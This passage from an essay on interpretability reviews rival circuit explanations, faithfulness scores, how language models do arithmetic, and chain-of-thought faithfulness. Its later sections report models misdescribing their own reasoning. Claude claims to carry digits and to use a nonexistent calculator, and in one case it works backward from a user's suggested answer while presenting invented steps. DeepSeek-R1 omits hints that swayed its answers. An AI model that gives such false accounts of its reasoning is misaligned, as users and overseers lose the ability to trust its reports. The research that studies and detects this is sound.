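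That argument makes linear maps a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that networks store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps could miss those concepts. They say their results make the linear restriction seem intuitively right, but they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

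Researchers could more easily justify a restriction on maps by what it rules out, because they wouldn't need to know in advance how the network stores information. A map is too flexible to be evidence of what training produced if it scores as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, or if it fails on new names.

They would not give a unique explanation, though. Méloux and colleagues allowed only one neuron per logic gate when labelling circuits, a much stricter rule than allowing any linear map, and still found hundreds of interpretations per circuit.

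### The dispute over group composition

Researchers have also reached different conclusions about the same kind of network without searching for rival explanations. The networks learned to combine permutations, or reorderings. For example, five books on a shelf have 120 possible orders. The network receives two reorderings of the books and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

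Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the rotations that Nanda and colleagues had found in modular addition. A *representation*, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. According to their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

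tr[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The score is highest when c has the same effect as the two shuffles together. The researchers reported finding ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the network's first layer and their product in its hidden layer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the network sorts shuffles into sets called *cosets*. One coset contains every shuffle that moves the book in place 5 to place 1.

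A neuron can check whether the combined shuffle belongs to this set by adding two numbers:

- If the first shuffle moves the book in place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, it contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4.
- If the second shuffle fills place 1 with the book from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, it contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4.

Suppose the first shuffle moves the book from place 5 to place 2, and the second moves the book in place 2 to place 1. The contributions are −2 and 2, which add up to zero. If the second shuffle had instead moved the book in place 4 to place 1, the total would have been −4. A total of zero means that the same book made both moves. The results for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

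Much of the evidence fit both accounts. In each case, removing the proposed components made the network perform worse, and the network's scores correlated with the formula above. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would produce this correlation without any matrix multiplication.

They therefore looked for results that only one account predicted. In their account, the computation depends on whether a neuron's total is zero. These neurons turn negative totals into zero, which loses information that other neurons have to supply. Replacing that step with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4, should therefore do no harm. When the researchers made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy was perfect and the error fell. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the two contributions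 cancel. Nearly all neurons also gave almost the same value to every shuffle in a coset, which the matrix account does not predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had missed part of the structure. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described can reorder a small set of vectors. For five books, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each shuffle reorders them in the same way as the books. A neuron measures where one reordered vector lies along a fixed line. The representation is therefore present, as Chughtai and colleagues thought. But the neuron can take only five values, one for each vector, so it gives every shuffle in a coset the same value, as Stander and colleagues observed.

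Wu and colleagues tested this account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for small transformers. They could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on this task, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

The interventions are good evidence against full matrix multiplication, and the proofs are good evidence that the combined account is more complete. For the other 55% of networks, the account may be wrong or incomplete, or small irregularities in the weights may have weakened the proof. Wu and colleagues call their work a step towards unifying the explanations.

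All three teams knew the mathematics of the task, could check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and could train as many copies of the network as they needed. Researchers who propose a circuit for a large language model have none of these advantages, and often have to rely on a faithfulness score to choose between candidates.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those scores identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its probabilities for all possible next words with the full model's. They then measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, mostly by how often it gave the same answer as the model, including the same mistakes. They call it *misranking* when the circuit rated more faithful does worse on the new prompts.

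One study ran four automated search methods on four language tasks, including identifying indirect objects and completing a range of years. When the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from another prompt, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the search method.

Most of these mistakes were small. On average, the preferred circuit did only 1 to 2 percentage points worse. Some of them may be due to chance, or to the difference between comparing probabilities and comparing final answers, rather than to a preference for the wrong mechanism.

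Other results are harder to explain in this way. Geng and colleagues also studied small models that other researchers had built to contain known mechanisms, and altered those mechanisms to create rival circuits. In one task, when they replaced the missing activity with zeros, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and an altered one. In those cases, the worse circuit scored an average of 61 percentage points lower on behaviour. When they used activity from other prompts instead of zeros, the rate fell to 1.1%.

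A circuit can get a good score even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well than a rival circuit. One proposed cause is *context distortion*, in which ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. The circuit can then score well because it copes well with artificial inputs.

To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This reversed the preference in 96 cases, on both the original and the new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of missing connections was enough. The researchers could try up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, so a typical selection might not reverse the preference. Still, the result shows that changing the signals from outside the circuits can reverse the ranking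 while the circuits stay the same.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that even a circuit that matches the model's answers on new prompts may not be the mechanism the model uses. They found a failure to identify which circuit behaves more like the model, which is an easier problem than identifying the right mechanism. They offer no replacement score, because restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

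### Circuits that depend on the examples

The choice of examples can also change which circuit researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 study by Méloux's team, in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found by one popular search method. If the paraphrased prompts call for the same behaviour, an account of the algorithm should still hold.

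Anani and colleagues developed a way to identify the stable parts of a circuit. They randomly delete examples from the original set, run a search method on what remains, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the final circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the results, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision about it.

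They proved that, with high statistical confidence, the decisions they do make would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. The guarantee then covers any four changes, however unusual the new examples are.

In tests on image and language models, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 80% fewer components. A circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept neurons that responded to teeth but left out an unstable neuron that responded to birds. Making no decision about unstable components apparently kept some accidental features of the example photographs out of the circuits.

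The guarantee does not cover paraphrasing the whole set, because that would replace every prompt. A stable circuit can also be wrong. If nearly every photograph showed a crocodile beside muddy water, changing four of them would probably not remove a mud-detecting neuron from the circuit. A search method with a consistent bias would produce the same mistaken circuit each time, and Anani and colleagues' method could certify it.

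### Whether process knowledge needs a unique explanation

Some philosophers of science would see no problem with several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They suggest that researchers could take a pragmatic view and require only that an explanation predict a network's behaviour or help people control it.

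Someone deciding whether to rely on a network usually doesn't need to know which algorithm it uses. Both algorithms for XOR are correct on all four inputs, so a user who believes the wrong one will still predict the network's outputs correctly. The same is true of the rival accounts of the book-shuffling networks, which answer correctly whichever account is true. The difference between the Clock and Pizza algorithms does matter, because only Pizza has trouble with certain pairs of numbers.

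For process knowledge, all explanations that survive testing must therefore imply the same answer about whether the system suits the situation and the goal, though they may differ about some internal steps. If 50 explanations of a network all imply that it will fail on long lists, users can keep long lists away from it without knowing which explanation is correct. But if 49 imply that it is safe and one equally well-supported explanation implies that it is not, users do not yet have the knowledge that process-based trust requires.

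A developer who wants to change the network needs an explanation that correctly locates the steps that produce its answers. Two explanations can predict the same answers but locate the steps in different parts of the network, and an edit based on the wrong one may have no effect or damage something else.

The pragmatic view also depends on what "predict" means. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on random networks predicted the results of swaps perfectly until the names changed. An explanation supports trust in a new situation only if it correctly predicts what happens in situations that were not used to find it. This test would eliminate many explanations that merely fit the data. It could not separate explanations that make the same predictions everywhere, but a user would not need to choose between those.

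Researchers do not yet know how often explanations that pass current tests disagree about new situations. They could find out by giving several teams the same network and a limited range of inputs. Each team would produce an explanation that passes the usual intervention tests, then use it to predict the network's behaviour on a different range of inputs, recording the predictions before anyone runs the network on them. If the explanations nearly always agreed and were right, the lack of a unique explanation would matter little for trust. If they often conflicted, passing the usual tests would not be enough to justify trust, even for a user who cares only about behaviour.

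The teams should work on both ordinary trained networks and networks built to contain a known algorithm. With a known algorithm, researchers could check whether the explanation that predicts best is also the true one. But the builders of such a network choose an algorithm that people can write down, and training may not produce an algorithm of that kind.

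## Whether the computation suits the goal and matches the model's stated reasoning

Even if every research team agreed on the algorithm inside a network, it could still be the wrong algorithm for the job. A description of the mechanism doesn't include a standard for judging it, so people have to specify what counts as a right answer and how many wrong ones they can accept. They also need to know the range of situations in which they will use the system. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit suits someone who writes short lists but not someone who writes long ones.

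Arithmetic is a good place to apply tests 3 and 4 because people have a method that always gives the right answer, the school method of adding columns and carrying. Unlike the small networks that did only modular addition, general language models learned to add from ordinary text, along with everything else they do. Researchers disagree about what method these models learned.

### Two accounts of how language models add

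In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two Llama 3 models and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models receive a number like 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

The researchers first looked for a circuit by replacing the activity of one component at a time with that component's activity on a different calculation. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, and MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer there. In Llama3-8B, this circuit's faithfulness score averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

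They then examined single neurons in those layers and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many responded to simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Another type responded when the first number was even. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but many of them together usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

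They wrote software to match neurons to such patterns, and it matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. When they removed every neuron that matched one pattern, accuracy on the calculations that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, while accuracy on other calculations fell less. Removing neurons that matched several features of one particular calculation lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics had apparently not replaced an earlier method.

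Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much closer to a single procedure. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, each model represents a number a by nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

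They call this shape a generalised helix. The first quantity records roughly how large the number is. Each value of T adds a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position on the T = 10 circle, which records the last digit. The T = 2 circle records whether the number is odd or even.

They worked out the procedure in most detail for GPT-J:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the prompt.
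2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the matching number.

This is a version of the Clock procedure, adapted to sums that do not wrap around. To test it, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix formula's approximation of the activation for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 with the different number's real activation and 3.09 with a polynomial formula. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This check matters because a flexible enough formula can be made to fit almost anything, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

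The account has a gap at step 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark know the step's inputs and outputs. They suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric identities from the modular addition network, but they could not isolate that calculation in the model.

### How far the accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so if their accounts are incompatible, at least one must be partly wrong. Some of the disagreement is probably about description. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a sum ends in 5. One team could classify it as a heuristic about last digits, and the other could say it reads the helix's circle for T = 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating features, but see them as one part of a larger mechanism.

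The teams disagree more seriously about whether the model represents the sum itself before it produces an answer. In a bag of heuristics, many neurons separately promote or suppress answers. In the Clock account, earlier layers build a single representation of the sum and later layers read it. There is good evidence for this representation in GPT-J. At some layers, the nine-part helix for a + b was a better replacement for the last position's activations than a 27-part statistical summary of those activations.

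The evidence is weaker for Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses modified algorithms. They note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in the closely related Llama3-8B behave differently from those in GPT-J. The helix also did worse than a statistical summary of the same size when GPT-J divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved x − a = 0. So the Clock may be a good account of how some models add small numbers, while a looser collection of rules may account for more of how other models do arithmetic, or how the same models do other operations.

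The model with the tidier algorithm is less accurate here. GPT-J, for which the Clock account has the most support, gets about 20% of the sums wrong, while Llama3.1-8B, for which it has the least, gets 2% wrong. A correct procedure can still give wrong answers when a network carries it out imprecisely.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used their account to investigate GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. They first suspected a failure to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The error seems to arise when the model reads the answer from the helix. Its scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so when the right answer is 95, 85 and 105 also score well. The scores also tilt slightly towards smaller numbers, which explains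 why the model's wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

This is useful process knowledge because it shows users that the last digit of GPT-J's answer is more reliable than the tens digit. Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of errors is less useful in practice, because it doesn't show users which calculations to avoid. They compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

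### Whether a set of heuristics is good enough

Nothing in Lee and See's definition of process requires an algorithm to be elegant, or to resemble the one that people learn at school.

Two rough rules can together guarantee an exact answer. Suppose one rule estimates a sum to within less than 5 and another gives its last digit. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one of them can be that close to the estimate. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. But if the estimate were 89, it would be off by 6, and the method would give 85, the nearest number ending in 5, instead of 95.

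A set of heuristics can therefore pass tests 3 and 4 within a known range, but the range is hard to know. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 1,160, whereas the school method works on numbers of any length. Someone who has seen a model add thousands of small numbers correctly could easily assume that it will also add larger ones correctly.

How accurate the model has to be also depends on the goal. Llama3.1-8B's 98% accuracy may be good enough for a rough split of a restaurant bill. But if its errors are independent, a set of accounts that depends on 20 such sums will be completely right only about 67% of the time.

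The verdict on tests 1 and 2 is mixed. "Check every pattern, add up the support for each answer and choose the highest" is an algorithm, and a person can follow any single rule in it, but nobody could add up the contributions of 3,200 neurons by hand to predict one answer. This is unnecessary for sums of two-digit numbers, because a computer can run all 10,000. This kind of testing, rather than knowledge of the mechanism, revealed the error rates.

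### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Their attribution graph for "36+59=" contained two main paths. On the path that estimated the sum, a feature for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. On the path that found the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95.

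The path for the last digit works like the table of one-digit sums that many people memorise. The school method has nothing like the path for the rough size, because it never estimates the total.

The researchers also asked the model the question in ordinary words and, after it answered 95, asked how it had got there. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But their graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features for rough sizes and last digits as before.

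Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which presumably describe the school method. Its own method for adding came from training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right, whether or not anyone had written that method down.

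Three separate questions arise about an answer like this one:

- Is the answer right? It is, since 36 + 59 = 95.
- Is the method sound? It is if the estimate is close enough, as it was here. A graph of one sum can't show how often that happens.
- Is the model's description of its method true? Apparently not, although the graph is incomplete and could have missed a further path.

The false description justifies the answer, because carrying the 1 proves that the sum is 95, but the description is a poor basis for predicting what Claude will do. Someone who believed it would expect Claude to add 30-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, because the school method works equally well for both. The two paths in the graph give no reason to expect this.

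Part of the real method is more widely useful than the description suggests. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references, where the model was predicting a year. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time. Nobody writing a specification for addition would have listed these situations. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model determines that these situations call for addition, so a user still can't tell from the mechanism when the model will add.

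### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Claude's story about carrying the 1 came after its answer, so it can't have affected the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call *chain-of-thought*. The model reads each written step when it produces the next, so the steps can help determine the answer. The model can also reach its answer in some other way and write steps that don't reflect how it did so.

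Lindsey and colleagues looked for both possibilities in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched the graph, which showed it working out the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph and think the model was guessing, though they can't rule out a calculation their method missed.

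In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer. The graph showed that the model divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. It had worked backward from the user's answer, although its written steps presented the answer as following from the cosine.

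To confirm this, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Each change made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also varied the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer, but on the square root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing.

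If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is close. A user who checked it roughly might accept both the number and the steps. If the user had suggested 2 instead, the model would presumably have written 0.4.

Anyone can vary a suggestion without access to the model's internals, and here that test alone showed that the written calculation did not determine the answer. The graph added the route from the user's 4 to the model's 0.8, but it did not show why the model used the suggestion at all, because these graphs don't explain attention. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem was somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. It would be harder to find an influence that nobody suspects.

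### How often models mention a hint

Researchers also use hints to measure how often written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The results depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged hints in 39% of the answers that the hints had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for the same model. The later study used more explicit hints, which a model may be more likely to mention, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 may also have changed between the two studies. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that models are starting to report their reasoning more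 fully. Even in the later study, the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint for about a quarter of the influenced answers.

Models trained to reason at length seem to be better at this than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they mentioned such cues significantly more often, across different types of cue and after adjusting for false positives. The paper hypothesizes that training with rule-based rewards may encourage faithful reasoning, but the models' developers had not published enough about their methods for anyone to confirm this.

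A model could score high on this test and still misdescribe its reasoning. Researchers can check only for influences that they inserted themselves, and a model that mentions every hint might describe its arithmetic as wrongly as Claude did. An explanation that mentions the hint can also include false steps. On the cosine problem, the model could have acknowledged the user's 4 and still claimed to have calculated 0.8.

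### A detector that uses circuits

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to recognise unfaithful reasoning from the model's internals, without inserting a hint. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, works like this:

1. In each sentence of the written reasoning, it selects a few informative tokens. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed what followed.
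2. It builds a small attribution graph for those tokens using transcoders. An auxiliary network compresses the graph into a list of numbers, which represents the computation behind the sentence.
3. It averages the model's activations over the sentence at one middle layer. This gives a second list of numbers, which represents what the sentence says.
4. It links the sentences into two larger graphs, one for the computation and one for the text, and calculates a distance s between them. If s is above a threshold, it flags the reasoning as unfaithful.

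The researchers train the detector on reasoning that people have already labelled. A faithful example adds s to the training loss, and an unfaithful one adds

max(0, m − s)

where m is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1, an unfaithful example at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7, and one at a distance of more than 1 adds nothing. Training therefore pulls the two graphs together for faithful reasoning and pushes them apart for unfaithful reasoning.

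Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning about four kinds of question. They compared it with several other methods, including a language model that judged the written reasoning against detailed criteria. The table gives accuracy and F1 as percentages. F1 is high only if a method catches most of the unfaithful reasoning without raising many false alarms.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer: accuracy | CIE-Scorer: F1 | Language model as judge: accuracy | Language model as judge: F1 |
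|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 60.8 | 52.9 | 59.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 70.3 |
| Biomedicine | 78.0 | 79.7 | 70.2 | 69.2 |

The detector was better on every measure, but its lead in F1 was small except in biomedicine. Its accuracy is also too low for a user to act on a flag alone. Suppose one piece of reasoning in ten is unfaithful, and the detector correctly classifies 78% of the faithful pieces and 78% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 pieces, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 198, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

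Selecting tokens takes much less time and memory than tracing every token. An earlier circuit-based detector ran out of memory on the logic and biomedical questions. CIE-Scorer reduced peak memory use by about half, and on the two sets that both detectors could process, it took 68% and 47% less time. It still requires access to the model's internals and transcoders trained for that model, so most people who use a commercial model can't use it. Performance also fell when the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on another, especially if one of the two was algebra. In most of those cases, its F1 was less than half its score when trained and tested on the same subject.

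A more basic problem with treating these scores as evidence about the model's real reasoning is that the labels came from people who applied set criteria to observable signs, such as steps that seem to rationalise an answer already chosen. An accuracy of 78% means the detector agreed with those people 78% of the time, and they may have been wrong about what the model computed. Both lists of numbers also come from the model's activations, and training adjusts the comparison between them until it fits the labels. A large distance is therefore a learned warning sign and does not directly show that the model computed one thing and wrote another.

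### Exposing false reasons and finding true ones

Even when CIE-Scorer is right, it shows only that the stated reasons are false. Lindsey and colleagues went further in their case studies. On the cosine problem, they found that the model had relied on the user's suggestion, not on the calculation it gave as its reason. The suggestion was a bad reason, and the user would want to know that the model had relied on it.

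When the model added 36 and 59, it represented the sum as being near 92 and as ending in 5. Both facts count in favour of 95, and both representations contributed to the model's answer. The mechanism here consists of states that represent reasons and affect the output accordingly, which is a reply to sceptics who argue that a mechanism is not a reason. This is unusually easy to see in arithmetic, because anyone can check that the two facts support the answer.

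In a harder case, from medicine, Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that her condition pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph supported this explanation. Features for pregnancy, and to a lesser extent blood pressure, activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. In this example the model's explanation seems to have been true, at least in outline, and a doctor could recognise it as a good one.

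The researchers were less successful with the case of a man who had swollen ankles and was short of breath. The model suggested asking about chest pain, a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions. They say that the model generally seems to use many heuristics at once on medical questions, some more clinically sound than others. Finding one sound heuristic among them doesn't show that it determined the answer.

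So interpretability has sometimes revealed a network's reasons, in short problems where researchers already knew what a good reason would look like. To show that it can do so more generally, researchers would have to identify the considerations behind an answer from the model's internals before reading its written rationale, then use them to predict how the answer would change if the facts of the case changed. The most informative cases would be those where the internal account and the rationale lead to different predictions. For example, if the man's swollen ankles mattered according to the rationale but not according to the internal account, researchers could remove the swelling from the description and see whether the answer changed.

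A few correct predictions of this kind would only expose more false rationales. The internal account would have to succeed on a large, varied set of cases chosen by other people, and do better than predictions based on the model's past answers alone. Researchers could then claim to know which considerations the model acts on. In the medical cases, they would still need a doctor to judge whether those considerations are good.
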